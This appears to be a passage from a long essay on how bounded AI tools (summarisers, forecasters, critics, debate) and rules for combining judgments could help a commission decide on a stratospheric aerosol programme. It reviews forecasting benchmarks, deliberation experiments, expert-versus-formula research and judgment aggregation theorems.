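Peters and Chin-Yee applied a strict standard, counting a change of tense as widening without asking whether the wider claim was true. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generics in science communication* that scientists often write in the same way. The newest models in the test date from early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But such mistakes are hard to notice, because a widened claim reads smoothly and contains no invented fact.

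Suppose a paper reports that eight of eleven climate models gave less summer rain over northern India in the second year after a large eruption. The summary reads "Stratospheric particles reduce the monsoon." It omits the region, the year and the three models that did not show this result, and it ignores the difference between one eruption and fifty years of flights. The commissioner can recover much of this with another bounded request, asking for the place, period and number of studies behind every claim.

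She can't fix the choice of subject in the same way, because what belongs in the two pages depends on the decision they are meant to inform.

### Summaries that people can answer back to

The commission also needs to know what people want. One advantage of summarising opinions rather than papers is that the people who hold them can read the summary and object. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built around this feedback at Google DeepMind. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

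About five people each spend five minutes writing a short opinion on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate statements for the group. Before anyone reads them, a second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The members then rank the top drafts and privately criticise the winner. The system writes new drafts that take account of the criticisms, and the members vote again.

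The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one extra member acted as mediator, after being trained and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more after the team adjusted for length. The groups did not criticise the human mediators' statements, so the comparison does not show how well mediators would do with a chance to revise.

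Criticism improved the machine's statements. In three other sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have liked it only because they had put effort into it, so the team tested another 50 groups, in which some of the new drafts came from a version of the system that was not given the criticisms. People ranked those drafts lower.

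Groups also ended up less divided, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. The same team found similar results with a demographically representative sample. The results on fairness were less clear. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but revised drafts tended to give the minority too much weight.

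None of these measurements shows whether the group was right. Five people may endorse a statement because it is vague, or because they share a mistake. The system doesn't inform anyone either. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system looks for common ground among people who are already informed.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that a system tuned to produce consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, since he did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the training data, the target and the voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

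The public may also be wary. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,850 Germans, people were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI was involved. The survey did not show them any AI output, so it measures first impressions.

The voting rule matters most for the commission. In an earlier version of the system, Tessler's team tried rules that ranged from counting everybody's preferences equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. If Indian farmers and European city-dwellers took part, those two rules could favour different statements about the particle programme. The machine applies whichever rule people give it, and it cannot collect opinions from people who have not been born yet.

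Reading and writing take time. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a follow-on in which AI representatives take part on people's behalf. This saves people much of the work, but they lose the chance to object to what was written in their names unless they go back and read it.

### How well AI systems forecast

A forecaster needs a question that will one day have an undisputed answer. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander wanted to know whether a project to end respiratory infections would succeed. He had to ask an AI system instead how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave 7 per cent, partly because the country doesn't routinely count colds, so it might be impossible to show that the rate had halved.

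AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute makes this comparison on ForecastBench, a set of questions whose answers nobody knows at the time. In the first results, published in *ForecastBench* (2024), the best models trailed the superforecasters. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the institute reported that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

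A failure to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The institute had also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) criticises this comparison, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome. *Not So Fast* objects that the people in the 2024 test worked largely alone, although teams do better, and that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, need little more than a database. It also points out that one earlier model's forecasts matched the market prices it was shown almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994.

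*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) supports the last point. It reports that by 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the market price they were given, and none had reliably beaten it. But those forecasters include the superforecasters, so the result raises as much doubt about the test as about the AI systems.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that a team of its best human forecasters beat a team of the best bots in four quarterly tournaments in a row, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. Individual bots still trailed the best human forecasters in May 2026. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the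 human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only four months.

AI systems now forecast events a few months away about as well as very good human forecasters, but whether they match the best teams remains unsettled. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one company's system produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars.

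Cheap forecasts may matter more to the commission than slightly more accurate ones, because they let it ask about hundreds of possible interruptions to the flights. But better probabilities don't automatically produce better decisions. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which combined models' predictions with existing forecasts, warns that its improvements are in accuracy, not in the quality of decisions made with the forecasts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that the main difficulty may now be working out how to use the forecasts.

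### What would happen if

The commission cares most about what its decision would change, so it wants conditional forecasts of how likely a famine is with and without the programme. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought current systems had improved but still trailed the top superforecasters.

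Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose severe and mild warming are equally likely, and governments are more willing to start the programme if warming is severe.

| Warming | Chance that governments start | Famine risk with the programme | Famine risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Mild | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The programme lowers the risk of famine from 40 to 30 per cent if warming is severe, and from 10 to 5 per cent if it is mild. But if governments start the programme, warming is probably severe, and the overall risk is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 per cent. If they don't, warming is probably mild, and the risk is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 per cent. A commissioner who compared 25 with 16 would wrongly conclude that the programme causes famines. She needs to compare the risk with and without the programme at the same odds of severe warming. At even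 odds, the risk is 17.5 per cent with the programme and 25 per cent without it.

The remedy is to make separate forecasts for each level of warming, and for anything else that affects both the decision and the outcome. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but not for an AI system, though someone still has to think of the factors. Alexander knows of one company that tries something like this, but of no study of how well it works. The institute is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which they can't do with the climate.

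### Trees that reach towards 2100

When an outcome is far away, forecasters can look for nearer events that would change their minds about it. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding such events, developed at the Forecasting Research Institute, and applies it to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would shift their estimates, and wrote 75 precise questions from the answers.

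Eight highly skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. A question scored well if it had a fair chance of changing their minds by a lot, so events that were very unlikely or wouldn't change their view scored low. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

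The best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, earned only about 6 per cent of the maximum score. The sample was small and the work was laborious, though McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could take over part of the question-writing. The method would suit the commission. For the harvests of 2100, it might lead the commission to ask whether a two-year trial will cut summer rain in eastern India by more than 5 per cent, or whether two of the paying governments will miss a payment before 2035.

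A tree of this kind replaces one distant forecast with several near ones and a set of links, such as "if rain falls by 5 per cent in the trial, our estimate for 2100 should rise from 20 to 35 per cent". The near forecasts will be scored as they come due, but the links can't be scored until 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series based on the same study, has an end date of 1 July 2100.

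Accuracy on near-term questions also does not reliably show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks, and the two groups disagreed widely. By mid-2025, 38 of their near-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* shows that the two groups had done about equally well overall, so their scores gave no reason to prefer either group's view of the distant future.

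### Questions that never earn a score

Forecasters, human or artificial, improve because somebody scores them. A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. One score proves little, since events with a probability of 30 per cent happen quite often. It takes hundreds of scores on similar questions to tell a forecaster's skill from luck.

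For outcomes a century away, researchers have neither the scores nor the hundreds of similar cases. The commission would have one particle programme, and its result would come after everyone involved had died. Researchers could instead test a model on events that have already happened, but the model has usually read about them. Metaculus's synthesis cites a study that found a 52 per cent gap between the scores of models told to pretend they did not know the answers and those of models that really did not know. Alexander knows of one study of forecasts over 25 years, and it tested only people.

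Questions of value, such as how much weight the unborn should have, have no outcome, however long one waits. The commission can replace such a question with one that has an outcome, such as whether most members of a citizens' assembly would approve the programme, or whether people in 2080 will be glad of it. A good forecaster may answer both accurately. But if children who grow up under the particles come to think them normal, most people in 2080 could be glad of a programme that wronged their grandparents' neighbours.

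The Habermas Machine shows how easily such a replacement happens. Its ranking predictor is a forecaster trained on participants' actual rankings, which provide plenty of data for scoring its predictions. The training therefore makes it better at predicting what people will endorse, but cannot teach it when they are wrong to endorse something.

### How much critics help

A critic takes a draft and returns objections. People can often check an objection more quickly than they could have thought of it, which is why much of the early work on AI assistance concerned critics. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People who saw its criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who didn't.

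McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did the same for computer code. Reviewers preferred the AI critic's comments to a human's in 63 per cent of cases where the code contained errors that a model had made naturally. The critic also invented faults. People working with it found about as many real faults as it found alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. This is the most direct support for giving a commission's staff a critic while leaving them to decide which objections hold.

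In a debate, two AI systems criticise each other's answers in front of a judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human judges, who chose between two answers to questions about stories they could not read. The debaters had read the stories and could quote from them. Judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models weaker than the debaters as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and results were mixed otherwise.

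Both findings are encouraging for the commission's factual questions, since the tools will have read far more than the commissioners. How well judges do when they already hold strong beliefs is less clear. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge disputed factual claims, including claims about Covid-19. Some judges heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides, and others heard only one adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 10 per cent overall, but by about 15 per cent for judges with mainstream beliefs and about 5 per cent for sceptical ones, so people who start out mistaken may gain least from it.

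The debate experiments used questions whose answers the researchers knew, but the commission will have no such answers for its questions of value.

### Errors and omissions

Critics find errors in what a draft says more easily than they notice what it leaves out. In Ought's study of film reviews, human judges often missed gaps too.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested models on a very simple version of this task in *AbsenceBench*. They gave a model a document and a copy with parts deleted, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model at the time, scored only about 70 per cent on a measure that combines the share of deletions a model finds with the share of its reported deletions that are real, even though the documents averaged only a few thousand words. Later models may well do better. A commission could also use ordinary software to compare two texts, but a draft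 recommendation has no complete original to compare it with.

A critic can still catch some omissions. If the draft never mentions the ozone layer, a model trained on the research on stratospheric particles will very probably point this out, because researchers discuss ozone so often. A critic can also check the draft against a list, such as a list of every group that objected at public hearings. It is much less likely to suggest an option that nobody has written about, such as an unusual way to share control of the aircraft.

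The bigger difficulty is deciding which omissions matter. Every draft leaves out nearly everything, so a critic asked for omissions can list sixty real ones, and somebody must then decide which three are serious. The research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment failed at this step. The experience of people who build forecasting bots is weaker evidence of the same problem. The best bots in a 2025 Metaculus tournament usually had separate stages for research, forecasting, criticism and combining the results, but one successful builder complained that the model in the final stage was bad at being genuinely critical.

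### Running the three together

Each tool's output can supply much of the material the others need. Suppose the summariser finds that studies disagree about rain in the second year after an eruption. A member of staff turns this into a question with a place, a date and a threshold, and the forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that summer rain in eastern India will fall by more than 5 per cent in at least one of the programme's first ten years. The staff write a draft around that figure, and the critic identifies an unsupported assumption that the paying governments will go on paying. The staff then ask the summariser how long governments have kept similar promises, and afterwards put a new question to the forecaster.

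| Tool | What it takes as given | What the other tools can supply | What people still have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Sources, and a sense of what matters | Weak steps that the critic has found; facts on which a forecast depends | The purpose of the summary; whose opinions to collect |
| Forecaster | A question with a date and a measurable answer | Evidence from the summaries; doubtful assumptions to turn into questions | The threshold that would change the decision; estimates that nobody will score in time |
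| Critic | A draft, and a standard to hold it to | Sources to check claims against; probabilities to compare with the draft's confidence | The aim of the draft; which faults are fatal |

When tools pass material to each other, they also pass on mistakes. If the summariser reports a result from eight of eleven climate models as "Stratospheric particles reduce the monsoon", the forecaster may treat that as settled and raise its probability estimate. The critic then compares the draft with the same summary and finds that they agree. The critic could catch the mistake if it had the original papers, as could the forecaster if it did its own research. These changes help less if all three tools run on the same underlying model, because that model may overgeneralise the finding each time it reads the papers.

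The last column also contains choices that look technical, such as the fall of 5 per cent that somebody picked as the threshold for rain. The forecaster needs a threshold but can work with any number, and the critic can ask for a justification. The summariser could find out how much rice an average field loses at 5 per cent. But a farmer with savings can survive a bad harvest that would make her neighbour lose his land, so whoever sets the threshold is also deciding whose losses count.

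## Combining separate answers by rule

The tools give the commissioners separate answers, such as a probability that a budget crisis will ground the aircraft, an estimate of lost rice and a list of weak steps in the draft. Someone has to combine these into one judgment. Psychologists have tested experts on this kind of task since the middle of the twentieth century, and the experts have usually done no better than simple arithmetic, even though weighing facts seems to take an experienced person's feel for the whole case. The judgments in these studies were much smaller than the commission's.

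### Experts against formulas

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the information and forms an impression. In mechanical prediction, a formula or table combines the information, so everyone who applies it correctly gets the same answer. Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Nearly all the studies concerned success in training, return to crime or recovery from severe mental illness.

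Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces several of the cases. At the University of Minnesota, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students by putting a school ranking and a test score into a formula. Counsellors made their own predictions from the same two numbers, plus further tests, questionnaires and an interview. The clerk's predictions correlated 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors. (A correlation is 0 when two things show no linear relation and 1 when they rise and fall in exact step.) The differences were not statistically significant, so the extra information gave the counsellors no measurable advantage.

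Another of Meehl's cases comes closer to testing recombination alone. Skilled judges read the records of clients' first interviews and rated several fairly complex factors. A crude formula that combined these ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress in 47 new cases. When the same judges predicted progress directly from the same records, they did no better than chance and disagreed with one another.

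*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found that mechanical prediction was on average about 10 per cent more accurate than expert judgment, though the two often did equally well. Meehl said in a 1996 preface to his book that experts had done better in no more than 5 per cent of the studies, while Grove and colleagues' figures ranged from 6 to 16 per cent, depending on the analysis. Mechanical prediction is only modestly more accurate, but it also costs much less than an expert.

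In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) explained these results by arguing that experts are good at choosing which information matters and scoring it, but bad at combining the scores. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors scored features of tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula based on their feature scores did predict survival. The formula still depended on the doctors' knowledge of which features to score.

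### Why crude weights work

A formula that adds up scores needs a weight for each one. The usual method, regression, finds the weights that would have best predicted a set of known outcomes. Dawes found that much cruder weights do nearly as well and sometimes better. At the University of Oregon, he compared ways of predicting how highly teachers would rate graduate students a few years after admission. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the teachers' later ratings. A regression formula based on test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's previous university reached 0.38 when he tested it on students it had not been fitted to. Weighting the three measures equally produced 0.48.

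The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students, so that comparison is weak. But equal weights also beat the average judge in the other four studies that Dawes tabulated.

A small example shows why exact weights matter so little. Suppose an outcome depends partly on two uncorrelated measures, X and Y, with the same average and spread. The best formula gives X twice the weight of Y, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome.

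| Formula | Correlation with the best formula | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2X + Y (best weights) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| X + Y (equal weights) | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| X + 2Y (weights swapped) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2X − Y (one sign wrong) | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The 0.95 is 3 (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) divided by the square root of 10, where 10 is the sum of the squared weights in the best formula (5) times the same sum for equal weights (2). Multiplying 0.95 by 0.50 gives 0.47, so equal weights are almost as accurate as the best formula. Getting the direction of one measure wrong reduces accuracy much more, but experts usually know the direction.

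Fitted weights also need plenty of data. Dawes reports that they predict new cases better than equal weights only with at least 15 or 20 past cases for each measure, and the commission has no past cases.

Formulas are also consistent, whereas a person may judge the same file differently on different days. Researchers have estimated the weights an expert seemed to be using and put them into a formula, which usually predicted better than the expert did. But formulas with random weights did about as well, provided each measure counted in the right direction, so the experts' choice of weights had added little.

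Crude weights are no longer good enough when options that score well on one measure usually score badly on another. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.8, for example, the formulas 2X + Y and X + 2Y have a correlation of zero, so two commissioners who used them would rank the options in unrelated orders. The commission may well face this situation once it has discarded every plan that is worse than another in all respects, because the remaining plans that cool more may also disturb rainfall more. The choice of weights then matters a great deal, and the weights can't be derived from past outcomes.

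Dawes describes a public decision that involved this difficulty. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, which they thought would stop attackers better. Opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what they wanted a bullet to do, and asked ballistics experts to score the available bullets on those points alone. The policymakers could not agree on how much weight to give stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. The bullet with the highest total score stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

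Dividing the question helped because both sides had been arguing about particular bullets, mixing ballistics with what the police should be trying to achieve. The equal weights were a compromise, and nobody showed that they were right. Eight bullets remained after ruling out any that another bullet beat outright, and different weights could have picked a different one of the eight. But almost everyone could prefer the winner to the standard bullet, because it was better in both respects. The commission is unlikely to have such an option, because any plan will probably help some regions and harm others compared with having no programme.

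### Breaking an estimate into factors

When people split a single estimate into parts, how the parts are combined also matters. To estimate how much rice eastern India would lose in a bad year, the commission can multiply the area planted by the usual yield per hectare and by the share of the crop lost.

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly assigned 151 people to answer questions either directly or in parts. People who answered in parts did better, especially on problems they knew little about. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, narrowed the claim to problems that involve estimating extreme and uncertain quantities. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting improved accuracy on nine such problems but not on six others. In their own experiments, 280 people made 1,078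 estimates across ten problems, and splitting again helped when the quantity was extreme and uncertain.

Splitting an estimate into factors replaces one large error with several smaller ones. Suppose the estimate for each of the three factors in the rice calculation is equally likely to be double or half the true value. In six of the eight possible combinations, two errors cancel and the result is off by a factor of two. In the other two, all three errors go the same way and the result is off by a factor of eight. A commissioner who has no idea how many tonnes of rice a region grows might be off by a factor of fifty if she guessed the loss directly, so even the worst case is an improvement for her. An agricultural statistician who could guess the total loss to within 20 per cent would do worse by using these three rough factors.

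This assumes that the errors are independent. If one mistaken belief makes all three estimates too high, the result is always eight times too large. For example, someone who thinks the region is bigger and more fertile than it is will overestimate both area and yield. The psychologist Donald MacGregor warns in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* that multiplying estimates is especially sensitive to such correlated errors. Adding estimates for separate segments, such as the loss in each district, is safer because an error in one district doesn't inflate the others. When estimates are multiplied, one bad estimate can ruin the result, just as one failed step rejects a whole claim under Ought's rule.

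Splitting an estimate into parts would therefore suit quantities that nobody on the commission has a feel for, such as the tonnes of material that aircraft would have to carry over fifty years. It is a poor substitute for evidence about the total. For example, the temperatures measured after Pinatubo are a better guide to how much an eruption of that size cools the surface than a product of guesses about particle sizes and sunlight.

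### Scoring the parts before forming a view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the business professors Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony turned the research on separate scoring into a procedure for large decisions in organisations, called the mediating assessments protocol. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2019, describes the procedure. People first choose the main points to assess, then assess each one separately on the evidence, and make an overall judgment only when all the assessments are complete.

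The commission might assess the programme on cooling, rainfall, cost, consent and the risk of a sudden stop. It would give each to a team that didn't know the other teams' scores. Members would then discuss all five scores, one at a time, before anyone argued for or against the programme.

Unlike Dawes's formulas, the protocol leaves the final step to the decision-makers' intuition. Kahneman said in an interview reported by NZ Herald that one of its essential purposes was "basically to delay intuition". People who form an overall view early tend to score everything afterwards to fit it, so their separate scores all reflect one opinion. In *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a later description, Kahneman and Sibony say the protocol's main aim is to reduce noise, meaning random variation between judgments that ought to agree.

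The protocol draws on research about hiring. The best-known example is Kahneman's redesign of the Israeli army's interviews with recruits in the 1950s, which he recalled in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Interviewers had to score six traits one by one, then close their eyes and give an overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the overall impressions from the old interviews had, and the eyes-closed score did just as well as the sum. This result counts against reading Meehl's evidence as a case for banning intuition, because intuition did well after interviewers had scored the traits separately.

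But it is indirect evidence for the protocol. An army interviews thousands of recruits and later sees how they perform. A company considering buying a rival decides only once, as the commission will, and usually never learns what would have happened if it had decided otherwise.

Agreement between a formula and people's own judgments can also be misleading, because seeing the formula's inputs can change those judgments. One of Dawes's crudest formulas predicted marital happiness by subtracting how often a couple argued from how often they made love. In one study, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, but only 2 of the 30 happy couples did. The formula correlated 0.40 with happiness in a later group of 27 people at Oregon, and 0.81 in a Texas study of 28 couples. Dawes suspected that the Texas figure was higher because participants there rated their happiness after counting.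 One of them decided to divorce when she saw the totals. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) therefore advises asking couples about the relationship before asking them to count.

The protocol uses this influence on purpose, so that the final impression reflects the scores. But the commission then can't treat a member's final impression as an independent check on the scores. If consent isn't one of the points of assessment, members may sincerely reach an overall view that gives it almost no weight. Whoever chooses the points therefore has great influence over the outcome.

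### Facts that the formula leaves out

All the comparisons between experts and formulas used many similar cases with known outcomes. Dawes also limited his claim to cases where the expert and the formula used the same information. He knew of no study in which experts did better under that condition, but an expert who knows something the formula leaves out may do much better.

Meehl gave the classic example of a case where a person should override a formula. The formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare.

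People tend to see exceptions to a formula too often. In one study that Meehl reviewed, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students. When they could see and change the formula's predictions, their own tended to be less accurate than the formula's, although the difference was of borderline significance. Dawes reports that a hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though nobody had found a clinician who did better overall. He also points out that making an exception for one applicant with a special talent means rejecting somebody with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

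For the particle programme, it may be impossible to tell a broken leg, a rare fact that should override the formula, from an ordinary case. In the tenth year, a volcanic eruption as large as Pinatubo's could add its particles to those from the aircraft. A new way of removing carbon dioxide could make the programme unnecessary. A formula that covered cooling, rainfall, cost and consent would ignore both, and there are no ordinary programmes from which to estimate how often such surprises happen.

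Dawes thought a formula could be used even without a track record. He gave the example of choosing students for their long-term professional fulfilment, which nobody can measure. People can still add up students' scores if they know which qualities matter and whether each one helps or hurts. To the objection that formulas might fail on distant outcomes, he replied that no one had given any reason to think experts' judgment would hold up better over time. The reply has force because neither formulas nor anyone's intuition has a record of predicting outcomes a century away.

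Dawes's method needs each measure to affect the outcome in the same direction, whatever the values of the others. For example, a longer programme might be better if governments keep paying and worse if they don't, in which case no fixed weight for duration is right. A simple sum can still work well when measures interact without reversing each other's effects. In one experiment that Dawes tabulated, the true value of an ellipse was calculated by multiplying its size, shape and shade in pairs and adding the products. More of any feature always raised the value, and an equal-weighted sum had a correlation of 0.97 with the true value.

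Questions of value have no outcomes to check a formula against, but a formula can still show how much weight people give each value and apply those weights consistently, assuming the values can be measured on a single scale. The philosophers Bishop and Trout hold that experts should sometimes hand their cases to a formula simple enough for a clever eight-year-old to use, but that finding the formula takes some expertise. So a bounded tool can do the adding, but someone who understands the problem well still has to decide what goes into the formula.

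### When majorities contradict each other

The commission must also combine its members' judgments. Suppose its three members, Amina, Boris and Clara, agree that the programme should go ahead only if it would work and its side effects are tolerable. Each applies that test correctly to their own beliefs.

| Member | It would work | Its side effects are tolerable | Authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
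| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

The commission as a whole believes that the programme would work, that its side effects are tolerable, and that any programme meeting both conditions should go ahead, yet it refuses to authorise the programme. Each member's views are consistent, but the majority opinions can't all be right.

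The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges. Most judges may find that a contract was valid, and most may find that the defendant broke it, yet most may still reject the claim because each of them doubts one point or the other. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that majority voting is not the only method with this problem. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions and also whether both are true. It requires three things of the procedure for combining their judgments:

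- Universal domain: the procedure must work for any combination of views, provided each member's own views are complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: the result must stay the same if two members swap their entire sets of views.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition must depend only on what members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The group's judgments must also be complete, meaning that the group accepts each proposition or its negation. They must be consistent and include whatever follows logically from them. The theorem is that no procedure meets all these requirements.

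The case of the three commissioners shows why. Together, anonymity and systematicity mean that whether the commission accepts a proposition depends only on how many commissioners support it, and in the same way for every proposition. "It would work" has two supporters, as do "its side effects are tolerable" and "it does not meet both conditions". If two supporters are enough, the commission accepts all three, which is a contradiction. If two are not enough, it doesn't accept "it would work", so it must accept "it would not work", which has only one supporter, Clara. One supporter is then enough, so the commission must also accept "it meets both conditions", which only Amina supports. That contradicts "it would not work".

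List and Pettit (2004) later compared the theorem with Kenneth Arrow's result, which shows a similar conflict between reasonable requirements for combining group members' rankings of options.

### What a group can give up

A group can still reach consistent judgments if it drops one of the requirements.

| Requirement dropped | What the commission does | Result for Amina, Boris and Clara |
|---|---|---|
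| Systematicity | Votes on the two conditions and deduces the decision | Authorises, although two of the three members are against it |
| Completeness | Votes only on the decision | Refuses, without any agreed reason |
| Anonymity | Adopts one member's judgments on everything | Authorises under Amina; refuses under Boris or Clara |
| Universal domain | Relies on members' views lining up | Still inconsistent, because their views don't line up |

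*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) explains the last row. It shows that the contradiction disappears if the members can be placed in a line so that, for every proposition, all who accept it stand on one side of all who reject it. If Clara doubted both conditions, the order Amina, Boris, Clara would work. Majorities would then hold that the programme would work, that its side effects are not tolerable and that it should not go ahead, which are the views of Boris, the middle member. With the members' current views, no order works, but discussion might change those views so that one does.

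Voting on the conditions (the premise-based procedure) gives the commission reasons it can publish. Voting only on the decision (the conclusion-based procedure) respects what most members want to do. The two procedures also tend to lead to different mistakes. Suppose each member judges each condition correctly 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others and of their own view on the other condition. If the programme meets both conditions, the commission authorises it in 61 per cent of cases under the premise-based procedure and 49 per cent under the conclusion-based one. If the programme fails one condition, the commission wrongly authorises it in 17 per cent of cases under the premise-based procedure and 11 per cent under the conclusion-based one. If the commission judges that starting a harmful programme is worse than refusing a good one, which is a value judgment, it has a reason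 to vote only on the decision.

The same choice arises when the commission runs several copies of a model and counts their votes. Meyerson and colleagues' program resembled the premise-based procedure because it settled each move in the Hanoi puzzle by vote before going on to the next. On a disputed recommendation, a program that worked this way could reach a conclusion that most of the copies would have rejected if each had answered the whole question alone.

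The theorem shows that a group can't always form its judgment by counting its members' answers to each question separately. At some point the group has to consider how its answers bear on one another and decide which to give up. The theorem does not show that a group is incapable of good judgment, or that one mind would judge better. Letting one member decide everything removes the contradiction but loses what the other two know.

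A bounded tool could compare the majorities after every vote, warn the commission when they conflict, and work out what each procedure would decide. Choosing between the procedures is much harder to hand over to a tool. The timing of that choice also matters, because a chair who already knew the three members' opinions could get the programme authorised by asking them to vote on the conditions, or stop it by asking them to vote on the decision. The commission can prevent this by choosing its procedure before anyone has said what they think of the programme.

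## The argument that judgment needs the whole picture

Rules for combining answers can only work on answers that somebody has already collected. Several philosophers have argued that good judgment depends on seeing a situation as a whole, which suggests that separate answers will leave something out however people combine them. Applied to bounded tools, their claims form an argument with four steps:

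1. Anything a person knows may bear on a judgment.
2. Nobody can list in advance what will bear on it.
3. A bounded task must receive its relevant material in advance.
4. So some of what matters falls outside every task.

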